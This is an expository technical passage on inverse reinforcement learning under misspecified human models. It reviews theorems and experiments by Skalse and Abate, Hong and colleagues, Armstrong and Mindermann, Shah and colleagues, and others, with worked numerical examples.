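When the shocks are independent and share one distribution, a person always chooses a better option more often than a worse one. An observer who wrongly assumes Gumbel shocks therefore still finds the best action in each state, as long as the shocks can be large enough to give every action some probability and the person does not plan for them.

The ranking can still be wrong. For the commuter who chose between train and car on some days and train and bus on others, the train's advantage over the bus was 1.98 times its advantage over the car if the shocks were normal, but the softmax rule gave 2.31. If car days are 2.1 times as common as bus days, taking the train only on car days is slightly better for the commuter than taking it only on bus days, but an observer using the softmax rule would rank these policies the other way round. This counts as a complete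 failure under the ranking standard, although the commuter would lose little from the mistake.

If the person plans for shocks and the observer knows this, the wrong shape can also change which action looks best. Suppose the shocks in the hallway are normal, with the same spread as Gumbel shocks with $\sigma = 1$. A choice among four equal doors then adds 1.320 to the value of the right-hand room, instead of 1.386. If the left door is worth 0.1 less than the others, the person goes left 21.7% of the time. An observer who assumes Gumbel shocks infers that the left door is worth

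$$1.386 + \log\frac{0.217}{0.783} = 0.10$$

more than the others. The error is only about $0.2\,\sigma$, but it is enough to change the answer when the doors are nearly equal.

### Measuring how wrong a reward is

The two standards cannot distinguish these small errors from disastrous ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore use a distance between rewards, which they and others had introduced under the name STARC. To compute it, the observer first removes everything that doesn't affect the ranking of policies. Among all rewards that differ from $R$ by potential shaping and redistribution, let $\bar R$ be the one with the smallest Euclidean length, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing $\bar R$ by its length removes the unit of reward. The distance is half of what then separates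 the two rewards:

$$d(R_1, R_2) = \frac12 \left\lVert \frac{\bar R_1}{\lVert \bar R_1 \rVert} - \frac{\bar R_2}{\lVert \bar R_2 \rVert} \right\rVert.$$

A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies the same way, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite order. Unrelated rewards are typically about 0.7 apart, and any reward that ranks some policies above others is 0.5 away from one that makes all policies equally good. A small distance also limits the loss from using the wrong reward. If $R_2$ ranks policy A at least as high as policy B, then switching from B to A loses at most a constant times the distance, where the loss is measured as a share of the gap in $R_1$ between the best and worst policies.

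For the traveller, the true advantages of the train were 1 and 2, and the observer inferred 2 and 1. If the traveller's choices don't affect where they book next, and both places are equally likely, the distance is

$$\frac12\sqrt{\left(\frac{1-2}{\sqrt5}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{2-1}{\sqrt5}\right)^2} = 0.32.$$

For the commuter with normal shocks, it is only 0.03.

Using this distance, Skalse and Abate prove that a small error in the predicted policy can make the inferred reward badly wrong. They show that in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including both softmax models, an arbitrarily small change to the policy can produce a distance arbitrarily close to 1. A commuter who takes the train 50.1% of the time and one who takes it 49.9% have opposite preferences, so an error of 0.2 percentage points could reverse the inferred ranking.

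Skalse and Abate say that this example is not too concerning by itself, because few people are so close to indifferent about everything. But they show that requiring the reward to have a certain size doesn't help. Potential shaping can supply nearly all of that size through large rewards that later cancel out, while the preferences that affect behaviour stay very weak.

A softmax observer could avoid the problem by knowing that these remaining preferences were neither very weak nor very strong. Any sufficiently small error in the policy would then cause only a small error in the reward. The distance also exaggerates the practical harm here, because it doesn't measure how much the person cares. A commuter who takes the train 50.1% of the time loses almost nothing if an assistant always books the car.

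### A slightly wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that no standard model tolerates a wrong discount factor. In 2024 they showed that even a nearly correct one does not guarantee a similar ranking of policies, although they had expected it to give one.

They explain the result with three states, where an agent can go from the first to the last either directly or through the middle one. Suppose a person can walk straight home, for a reward of 0, or stop at a café. Walking to the café gives a reward of $a$, and walking home from it gives $b$. There is nothing to decide at the café, so the person's choices depend only on $a + \gamma b$.

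Suppose the person discounts by 0.9. Here are two rewards that fit the same behaviour:

| $a$ | $b$ | Value of the detour at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Value of the detour at $\gamma = 0.89$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −179 | 200 | 1 | −1 |

The two rewards differ by potential shaping, with a potential of −200 at the café. This subtracts 0.9 × 200 = 180 from the reward for going there and adds 200 to the reward for leaving. The changes cancel at a discount factor of 0.9 but not at 0.89, where the later 200 is worth only 178.

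Suppose that the person's true rewards are −179 and 200, and that the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.89. Rewards of 1 and 0 fit the behaviour perfectly, so the observer may well infer them. At 0.89, the detour is better under the inferred rewards, but walking straight home is better under the true ones. Comparing the rewards at 0.9 would not guarantee that they agree, because rewards of 179 and −200 also fit the behaviour at 0.89 but give the detour a value of −1 at 0.9.

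If the observer's error were 0.005 instead of 0.01, amounts about twice as large would produce the same disagreement. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if a model is unaffected by potential shaping, and actions have any influence on the next state, then no error in the discount factor is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards. The inferred reward could therefore be as far from the true one as a reward that makes all policies equally good. They point out that researchers' estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely, so errors much larger than 0.01 are likely.

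Limiting the possible rewards can reduce the harm from errors in the rationality model. If only one transition has a nonzero reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best, so assuming the wrong discount factor does no harm under the optimal-policy standard. Skalse and Abate suggest looking for other restrictions that would exclude the bad cases, but the true reward would also have to satisfy them.

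### How the discount result depends on shaping

The walker's rewards were chosen to be large and to nearly cancel. An error of 0.01 reverses the advantage of the detour only if the rewards are about 200 times as large as that advantage. Few people have such strong and closely balanced preferences about cafés, but an investor who pays £179 now for £200 later is in a similar position.

Less extreme cases arise when a benefit lasts a long time. Suppose someone with a monthly discount factor of 0.99 is indifferent about paying 99 for insulation that will save them 1 every month, starting next month. An observer who knows the price but assumes a discount factor of 0.98 will infer a saving of 2.02 a month. The error of 0.01 roughly doubles the inferred benefit because it reduces the total weight on future savings from 99 to 49.

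The proof also relies on an ambiguity that exists even when the discount factor is correct. An observer who knew that the walker's discount factor was 0.9 still couldn't tell the two rewards in the table apart. Skalse and Abate show that a reward learned with a correct model can be at the maximum distance of 1 from the true one if the two are compared at a different discount factor, however small the difference.

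An anchor action removes this ambiguity and can make the inference much less sensitive to errors in the discount factor. For the worn machine, the observer knew that replacement cost the same for any machine, and estimated the immediate reward of replacing it minus that of keeping it as $0.562 - 1.735\,\gamma$. This is −1 with the correct discount factor of 0.9, −0.98 with 0.89, and −0.83 with 0.8. The error in the estimate is proportional to the error in the discount factor, and all three estimates correctly imply that replacing the machine costs more than keeping it.

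An observer can also get the right answer by using the same wrong discount factor for both inference and planning. If the walker's observer infers a reward with a discount factor of 0.89 and then plans with 0.89, the plan will include the detour, which the walker prefers. This always works for Boltzmann-rational behaviour in the original environment, because the most common action is the same under the assumed and true processes. The advice may be wrong if the observer uses the reward with a different discount factor or in a changed environment. Switching to a better estimate of the discount factor without inferring the reward again could therefore make the advice worse.

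### A slightly wrong transition model

Skalse and Abate prove the same result for a wrong transition model, using redistribution instead of shaping. They illustrate it with a grid whose opposite edges are joined. In one version, the agent always moves where it intends. In the other, the floor is slippery, so a move to the right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up-right, or diagonally down-right, and moves in other directions slip in the same way.

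Two rewards can be identical on the slippery floor and opposite on the dry one. Suppose the first gives 1 for any movement with a rightward part and −1 for any with a leftward part. The second gives −1 for moving straight right but 2 for either rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed for leftward moves. Both give 0 for moving straight up or down. On the slippery floor, trying to go right is worth 1 on average under the second reward too, since $(-1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1$. If someone with the second reward walks on the slippery floor, they try to go right. An observer who thinks the floor is dry could infer the first reward and conclude that the person would also go right on a dry floor, when they would actually go left.

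The slippery and dry floors are different enough to make the error large, but the theorem covers errors of any size. As with discounting, a tiny error does this much damage only when the rewards are extreme. The tourists' noodle shop was open on 90% of evenings. An observer who was wrong about that figure by one percentage point would be misled this badly only if they considered rewards such as −19 for finding it open and 181 for finding it shut, which anyone who knows why people go to noodle shops can rule out.

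An observer can rule out redistribution by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and action. Potential shaping remains a problem because its average effect depends on the transitions. This is why the false rewards for the worn machine gave wrong predictions when the supplier started delivering worn replacements.

### When a small model error gives a small reward error

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It describes the reward by a list of parameters $\theta$, such as the weights on fare and travel time, and measures the reward error by the squared distance between the inferred $\tilde\theta$ and the true $\theta^*$. It measures the model error by the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the person's actions under the true process to their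 probability under the assumed model. It assumes that a unique set of parameters fits the data best, to study errors in the model separately from ambiguity in the reward.

Hong and colleagues begin with a worst case. For any log of continuous actions, such as steering angles, and any assumed model, they construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the model in KL divergence, in every state and under every reward, but for whom the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible. This demonstrator has narrow spikes of extra probability at exactly the recorded actions. For example, if the log records a driver turning the wheel by 3.217 degrees, then under the true reward the driver strongly favours that exact angle but not 3.216 or 3.218. The spike is too narrow to add much to the KL divergence, but it changes which reward makes the log most likely. They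 consider this case unlikely in practice because the bias has to match the particular log.

Their positive result assumes *strong log-concavity*. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c > 0$. They then prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D,$$

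where $D$ is the KL divergence at the true reward, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits.

With unlimited data, the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ maximise the average log-probability of the recorded actions under the assumed model. Because of the curvature, this average is lower at the true parameters $\theta^*$ by at least $\tfrac{c}{2}\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2$. No parameters can give a higher average than the process that produced the actions, and that process's average exceeds the assumed model's at $\theta^*$ by exactly $D$. So $\tfrac{c}{2}\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2$ is at most $D$.

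For example, suppose the train is better than the car by 1, so the softmax rule predicts that a commuter takes it 73.1% of the time. This commuter's shocks differ slightly from those the rule assumes, and the true share is 78%. The divergence is 0.0064. If the observer knows that the advantage is between −2 and 2, $c$ is 0.105, and the error can be at most 0.35. The observer would infer an advantage of 1.27, so the actual error is 0.27. If the advantage could be between −5 and 5, the maximum error would rise to 1.38, because the softmax curve is almost flat when one option nearly always wins.

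The guarantee is weaker for the man at the doughnut shop. He was better off at the café by 1, so the softmax rule predicted that he would have a doughnut on 27% of visits, but he had one on 80%. The divergence is 0.61, almost a hundred times the commuter's. With the same range of preferences, the bound allows an error of up to 3.4, and the actual error was 2.4. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out large errors when an observer uses the softmax rule on people with strong biases.

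Hong and colleagues illustrate their condition with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward of chocolate should never make them prefer vanilla. They also give a simple navigation problem where the condition fails. Read literally, the condition also excludes some ordinary models. If both fare and travel time matter, a single choice between two options depends on only one combination of their weights, so its log-probability is flat in some directions. With unlimited data, however, the short argument above needs only enough curvature on average across the logged choices, which varied fares and travel times can provide.

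They then tested the idea on simulated people with various biases, in small grids and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game with continuous control. When their condition was likely to hold, small divergences between the true and assumed models did not lead to large reward errors. They found the same with a bias derived from real people's demonstrations. This is useful evidence that the spiked demonstrators are not typical, but the tests covered only two simple kinds of task, so it is still unclear how often the condition holds elsewhere.

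### Why the two groups disagree

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique best-fitting reward, since many rewards usually fit equally well. They also call strong log-concavity an opaque condition and object to measuring errors by the distance between parameters. If the train's true advantage is 0.01, an observer who infers −0.01 is off by only 0.02 but reverses the preference. An observer who infers 20 when the true advantage is 2 is off by 18 but still ranks the options correctly.

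Hong and colleagues accept that better measures of reward similarity would improve their work. They chose not to measure how well a policy trained on the inferred reward performs, because some new environment could always magnify a small difference between rewards. But the difference between 2 and 20 matters for an assistant that must weigh a train fare against a traveller's time, and Skalse and Abate's distance would ignore that difference in a problem with only one choice.

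The groups also define a small error in the model differently. In Skalse and Abate's discount result, changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.89 is a small error. Hong and colleagues measure error by the difference in predicted behaviour. For the walker with rewards of −179 and 200, that change reduces the predicted share of detours from 73% to 27%, which is a large error by their measure, so their bound allows a large error in the reward. For the owner of the worn machine, the same change reduces the predicted chance of replacement only from 63.7% to 63.3%.

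Their theorems are therefore compatible. If shaping is unrestricted, the likelihood is flat in the directions that shaping changes, so it isn't strongly log-concave and Hong and colleagues' bound doesn't apply. The likelihood can be curved enough for the bound to hold when an anchor or a short list of features rules out shaping, but that restriction also removes many of the rewards that Skalse and Abate's counterexamples depend on.

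Skalse and Abate's guarantees must also hold for every possible reward, so a single bad case rules them out. They note that a model that fails this test could still give accurate rewards for most people, and that an observer with good reason to expect certain kinds of reward could use a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. They still consider their results a serious challenge to inferring preferences from behaviour, and recommend examining learned rewards carefully and combining demonstrations with other data. An observer can start by inferring the reward again under several plausible discount factors and transition models. For the worn machine, every discount factor above 0.33 implies that replacing costs more than keeping, while for the walker a change of 0.01 can reverse the answer.

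## Learning the demonstrator's errors along with the reward

A wrong rationality model can ruin the inferred reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that an observer can't learn the model and the reward together from behaviour alone, however much of it there is. Every working method adds an assumption or another kind of evidence, and the methods fail in different ways when what they add is wrong.

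### Why behaviour cannot separate errors from preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that behaviour comes from a reward and a *planner*, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of a person's skill, noise and bias. They also assume that the observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up, so further observation could add nothing.

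Their first theorem is that every reward fits every policy. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. Less absurd planners cause the same trouble. Each of these pairs explains a commuter who takes the train on 88% of mornings:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Softmax rule with $\sigma = 1$ | Train better by 2 |
| Softmax rule plus a habit that adds 3 to the train | Train worse by 1 |
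| Reversed softmax rule, which favours worse options | Train worse by 2 |
| Takes the train on 88% of mornings whatever the reward | Anything |

Watching people in several environments can identify a reward if the observer knows the planner, but it doesn't help when the observer has to learn the planner too. In every environment, someone who seeks the worst outcome under one reward behaves exactly like someone who seeks the best outcome under its negative.

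Scientists usually choose among explanations that fit equally well by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than a million bits. But the pair "follow this policy whatever the reward" and "all rewards are zero" needs only a few bits more than the policy, so it is close to the shortest possible. The same is true of a pair in which the person's actual actions have a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and the planner takes the largest immediate reward. An assistant using the first pair would infer that the person wants nothing, and one using the second would infer that the person never makes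 a mistake.

The reversed pair is just as hard to exclude. It can be described by adding two minus signs to the correct pair, one to make the planner do the opposite and one to flip the sign of the reward. If each extra bit halved a pair's probability, a ten-bit difference would favour the pair with the shorter description by about a thousand to one, but either pair could have the shorter description, depending on the programming language.

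Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of someone's biases is more complex than the useless pairs. It would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and one person's view can change with the order of the questions, so the account would contain information that isn't in the behaviour. They offer this argument as a conjecture, whereas their result about simple pairs is a theorem. The theorem assumes a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as negation are short to write, because someone could design a language that gave the right pair a one-character name.

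### Assumptions and evidence from outside behaviour

Other definitions of simplicity don't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the useless pairs are still among the simplest when a program's running time is counted as well as its length. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows a planner that chooses the action with the largest immediate reward.

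Asking people what they want adds nothing to a complete policy, which already includes their answers. To learn from those answers, the observer has to assume that people know what they want and try to answer truthfully. Another proposal treats biases as the best use of limited brainpower in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this requires human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false.

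Evidence from inside the decision process is more promising. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one hand could beat hers, and Bob is betting as if he has it. She calls. She may want the money and think she will probably win because her cards are strong, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is high, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when the chance is low. The observer would need to know what the program's variables stand for, and the equivalent would be much harder to establish for a human brain.

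People constantly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they did not get from observation alone. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. For example, merely assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the reversed planner. The theorem therefore shows that an observer cannot learn without assumptions, but it leaves open how much an observer can learn with modest ones.

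### Learning a planner from simulated people

A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and finishes late. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, point out that an observer who assumes noisy rationality can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish late. An observer who wrongly assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again, which the student would not want.

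They tried to learn the planner with a neural network whose layers imitate the repeated substitution that solves a Bellman equation. The network takes a map and a reward and returns action probabilities. The observer can hold the reward fixed and adjust the network to fit a demonstration, hold the network fixed and adjust the reward, or adjust both. All versions assume that people plan in the same way in similar tasks, and each of the two main ones adds something else:

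- *Known rewards.* The observer trains the network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then freezes it and infers the rewards behind 1,000 others.
- *Near-optimality.* The observer first trains the network to imitate 7,000 simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations with unknown rewards.

Each demonstration was a complete policy for a 14-by-14 grid with rewards in seven squares. Shah and colleagues simulated an optimal person, five biased ones and a noisy version of each, twelve in all. The table shows how much true reward an optimal planner earned using the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column is for a person who discounts hyperbolically, doesn't anticipate temptation and chooses noisily.

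| How the observer gets the planner | Average of all twelve | Optimal person | Noisy hyperbolic person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal behaviour, then fixed | 67.0% | 87.3% | 52.8% |
| Network trained on softmax behaviour, then fixed | 79.7% | 73.9% | 77.3% |
| Learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 98.5% |
| Learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 75.8% |
| Learned from a random start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
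| Exact calculation in place of the network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 47.7% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is much smaller than the loss from using a network instead of an exact planner. Their results support this for the six people who made no random errors. The exact planner scored at least 87.5% for each of them, although it wrongly assumed that five had no bias. But it scored only 8.7% for an otherwise unbiased person who chose by the softmax rule, and averaged over all twelve people it did worse than both learned planners. An exact planner that allowed for the right amount of noise might have done better than all three.

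The random start adds no assumption about rationality, and it fails as Armstrong and Mindermann would predict, but it predicted behaviour best. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls of the grids, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal person's actions, compared with 63.6% for the near-optimal start and 25.7% for the exact planner. The exact planner's score was low partly because several actions are often equally good. Training a planner and a reward together lets the network use the reward as an arbitrary code, which can help it predict actions even if the reward doesn't reflect what the person wants.

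The near-optimality assumption is weakest for people who are far from optimal. For the noisy hyperbolic discounter, the learned planner did no better than a fixed softmax planner. Learning from tasks with known rewards worked very well there, but that method depends on the bias being the same across tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people have different rules of thumb for different tasks. For example, a student who underestimates how long a paper will take may be excellent at judging how long dinner will take.

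### Estimating each person's skill

Many logs combine the behaviour of people of different ability. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) assume that everyone shares one true reward, with feature weights $w$, but that demonstrator $i$ acts on slightly wrong weights $w + \delta_i$ and has a personal noise scale $\sigma_i$. Otherwise, each person follows the maximum-causal-entropy model.

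The algorithm starts from a guess for all these numbers and computes the policy it implies for each person. Let $\Delta_i$ be the person's recorded feature totals minus the totals predicted by that policy. The algorithm then changes the weights in proportion to

$$\text{change in } w \propto \sum_i \frac{\Delta_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \text{change in } \delta_i \propto \frac{\Delta_i}{\sigma_i},$$

so noisier people have less influence on the shared reward. If the predicted policy earns more than the person did, judged by that person's own weights, the algorithm raises $\sigma_i$. It repeats these steps until the predictions match the records. Beliaev and Pedarsani report that the method succeeded against comparable ones, using both simulated and human demonstrations.

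The records can't show how much of a person's behaviour comes from $w$ and how much from $\delta_i$. Suppose three commuters choose the train over the car with log-odds of 2, 1 and −1. A shared preference of 0 with personal errors of 2, 1 and −1 fits perfectly, and so does a shared preference of 100 with errors of −98, −99 and −101. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true weights are among those that make the data most likely, but note that other weights make the data just as likely.

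The result therefore depends on where the search starts. If $w$ and every $\delta_i$ start at zero and move in steps of the same size, $w$ always equals the sum of the $\delta_i$. With all noise scales held at 1, the search for the three commuters ends at $w = 0.5$, the sum of their log-odds divided by four. This is a reasonable compromise if people's errors point in different directions. But if ten men give in to the same doughnut shop on 80% of visits, the same calculation gives a shared preference for doughnuts of $10 \times 1.386 / 11 = 1.26$, although all ten would be better off at the café.

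### Ranking the demonstrations

The man at the doughnut shop could help the observer by ranking his days in the evening. If he puts the days with a café lunch above the others, the observer can conclude that the café is better for him, even though he went there only one time in five.

In 2019 Daniel Brown and colleagues developed a method that uses rankings of this kind. It trains a reward function to give higher totals to better-ranked demonstrations, using the Bradley–Terry formula for each pair, and then trains a policy on that reward. If a robot carries a cup more steadily in the better-ranked demonstrations, the learned reward may favour a steadier path than any of them shows. A follow-up in 2020 generated the rankings automatically, by adding increasing amounts of random noise to an imitation of the demonstrator and assuming that more noise makes the result worse.

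Ranking demonstrations replaces an assumption about the demonstrator with one about the judge, who may also be biased. If the better demonstrations are both steadier and slower, rankings can't separate the two features, and the learned reward may favour slowness. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival method, adds that rankings don't help when demonstrators are equally good overall but skilled at different things. It also notes that the theory behind ranked demonstrations gives conditions for doing better than the demonstrators, which is a weaker guarantee than recovering what they were trying to achieve.

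### Decisions under uncertainty

An emergency doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, assign a loss of $c$ to needless treatment and $1 - c$ to a missed heart attack. If the probability of a heart attack is $q$, the expected loss is $c(1-q)$ from treating and $(1-c)q$ from not treating. Treating minimizes expected loss whenever $q$ is at least $c$, so an observer who knows $q$ for each patient can find $c$ from the probability at which the doctor starts treating.

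If tests were perfect, $q$ would always be 0 or 1, and doctors with very different values of $c$ would make the same decisions. The uncertain cases are the informative ones. To estimate $c$ to within $h$, with a probability of at most $\alpha$ of missing by more, it is enough to observe

$$m = \frac{1}{p\,h}\log\frac{2}{\alpha}$$

patients, where $p$ measures how common patients with $q$ near $c$ are. If all values of $q$ are equally common, $p$ is 1, and 74 patients are enough to find $c$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If borderline patients are a tenth as common, the observer needs 738. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can do better than this by more than a constant factor.

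Laidlaw and Russell then consider a doctor who ignores some of the evidence but makes the best decisions possible with the rest. Suppose the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, and treats patients whose risk by those measures is at least 20%. The doctor treats everyone in a group with a 30% risk, including patients whose heart tracing lowers their risk to 5%. In a group with a 15% risk, the doctor treats no one, even patients whose tracing raises their risk to 55%. No value of $c$ is consistent with treating at 5% and not at 55%, so the observer can tell that the doctor isn't using all the evidence. If the observer knows which evidence the doctor uses, they can infer from these two groups that $c$ is between 0.15 and 0.30, and the formula for $m$ still holds with the doctor's risk estimates from that evidence in place of $q$.

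If the observer has only a list of what the doctor might be ignoring, $c$ can still be recoverable, but the number of patients needed rises with the square of the precision. The guarantee also requires that a small change in $c$ not suddenly make the doctor's rule much harder to imitate under the other possibilities on the list. Laidlaw and Russell construct a case where this condition fails and $c$ can't be identified.

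These theorems assume that the doctor applies the rule without random slips and judges the chosen evidence correctly. A doctor with $c = 0.2$ who thinks every risk is half its true size will treat only when the true risk reaches 40%, and the observer will wrongly infer that $c$ is 0.4, the same mistake as with the tourists and their old guidebook.

If we assume only that the doctor is nearly optimal, $c$ remains uncertain even with unlimited data. Suppose all values of $q$ are equally common and the doctor treats whenever $q$ is at least 0.25. The average loss from using 0.25 as the threshold instead of $c$ is $(0.25 - c)^2/2$. An observer who allows a loss of up to 0.00125 can conclude only that $c$ is between 0.2 and 0.3.

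### Fixing the reward and inferring the errors

The observer can also reverse the problem, as Anderson and colleagues did with the tennis players. Suppose medical guidelines recommend treatment once the risk of a heart attack reaches 30%, and a doctor starts treating at 20%. If the observer takes the guidelines as the right reward, the doctor behaves as if the odds of a heart attack were 1.7 times the true odds.

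*Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) turns this into a general method. The investigator divides the parameters that shape behaviour into *normative* ones, which are fixed in advance, and *descriptive* ones, which a computer adjusts until simulated behaviour matches the recorded behaviour. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning fixes the planner and infers the reward. The paper accepts that behaviour alone reveals nothing about the planner or the reward, but argues that an investigator can choose what to fix and need not assume optimality.

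Its main example is a person with limited capacity to process information, who maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \alpha_1 I_{\text{actions}} - \alpha_2 I_{\text{beliefs}} - \alpha_3 I_{\text{evidence}}.$$

The three $I$ terms measure how far the person departs from a default way of acting, from neutral beliefs about how the environment works, and from a default way of interpreting new evidence. The fitted $\alpha$ values describe the person. For example, someone with a high $\alpha_1$ rarely adapts their actions to the situation. If only the first term applies and every action is equally likely by default, the model is the maximum-causal-entropy model with $\sigma = \alpha_1$.

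Clinicians can then be compared by how flexible or optimistic they seem, which a reward alone would not show. *Inverse Decision Modeling* presents the result as an "as-if" description and makes no claim about what happens in a clinician's head. But as with the tennis players, an error in the fixed part of the model shows up as a bias in the person. The doctor who treats from 20% may have accurate beliefs and think that a missed heart attack is worse than the guidelines assume. Laidlaw and Russell's method would hold the doctor's beliefs fixed and infer that preference from the same decisions.

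### Keeping every reward that fits

An observer can keep every reward consistent with the evidence, instead of choosing one, and look for a plan that does well under all of them. If the observer assumes nothing about the demonstrator's planner, every possible reward is consistent with the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, in this case, any plan has at least half the largest possible regret under some reward, so the observer has to narrow the set of rewards before it is useful.

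Kim and colleagues narrow it with an upper limit $b_k$ on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance. They assume that all demonstrators share the same true reward, but make no assumption about why the demonstrators fall short. To make the limits comparable, they require rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all states and actions.

For example, suppose the man from the doughnut shop has the doughnut on 80% of visits and loses at most 0.4 a visit by not always choosing the better lunch. If the café is better by $x$, he loses $0.8x$, so $x$ is at most 0.5. If the doughnut is better by $x$, he loses only $0.2x$, and the limit on his loss rules out nothing. A second diner goes to the café 90% of the time and loses at most 0.05, so the doughnut can be better by at most 0.056. Together, the two limits place the café's advantage between −0.056 and 0.5, which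 nearly rules out a preference for doughnuts without the observer having to model temptation.

For sequences of decisions, let $d_k(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that demonstrator $k$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\mu(s)$ be the probability of starting in $s$. A reward $r$ stays in the set if some function $v$ satisfies

$$v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

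$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu(s)\,v(s) - \sum_{s,a} d_k(s,a)\,r(s,a) \le b_k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

The first condition makes $v$ at least as large as the value of acting optimally. The second then ensures that each demonstrator is within $b_k$ of optimal. Both are linear in $r$ and $v$, so standard linear programming can search the set.

Each new demonstrator adds a condition, so the set can shrink but not grow. If the limits are correct, the true reward stays in the set. Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error by how much the truly optimal policy could lose under the worst reward in the set. This error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a low limit. It can also be small when every demonstrator is poor, as long as their skills together cover the task. In that case, each seriously wrong reward must put at least one demonstrator over their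 limit, which requires limits close to the demonstrators' actual shortfalls.

An error can be small by this measure even if the observer hasn't found the true reward, because a reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal and so satisfies every limit. To exclude such a reward, Kim and colleagues choose the reward in the set that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy known to be worse, such as acting at random. This again gives a single reward, but it adds another assumption.

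They tested the method on grids of 20 by 20 squares with 20 portals, some of which are useful shortcuts. In one test, the first demonstrator knew how to use one portal, the second knew two, and so on. In the other, each demonstrator knew a different single portal, so none of them was close to optimal. The table shows how much the optimal policy lost under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 maps.

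| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each better than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each better than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second test is more impressive because the observer assembled a nearly correct reward from people who each knew a twentieth of the answer. The maximum-entropy method gives high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, so their shared ignorance distorted the reward it learned. But that method used the same fixed noise scale for everyone, so the test didn't compare the observer with Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, which estimates each person's noise and errors.

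Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic problems that require calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The model scored a perfect answer above a nearly perfect one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than the 50% from giving every answer the same score.

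In practice, the observer may not know the limits. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data, but this check needs a measure of performance that doesn't come from the demonstrators' choices alone. Suppose the café is better by 0.5, but the observer believes that the first diner loses at most 0.1 a visit. The café's advantage then appears to be between −0.056 and 0.125, which excludes the true value. Because some rewards still satisfy both limits, the observer can't detect the mistake from the two diners' choices.
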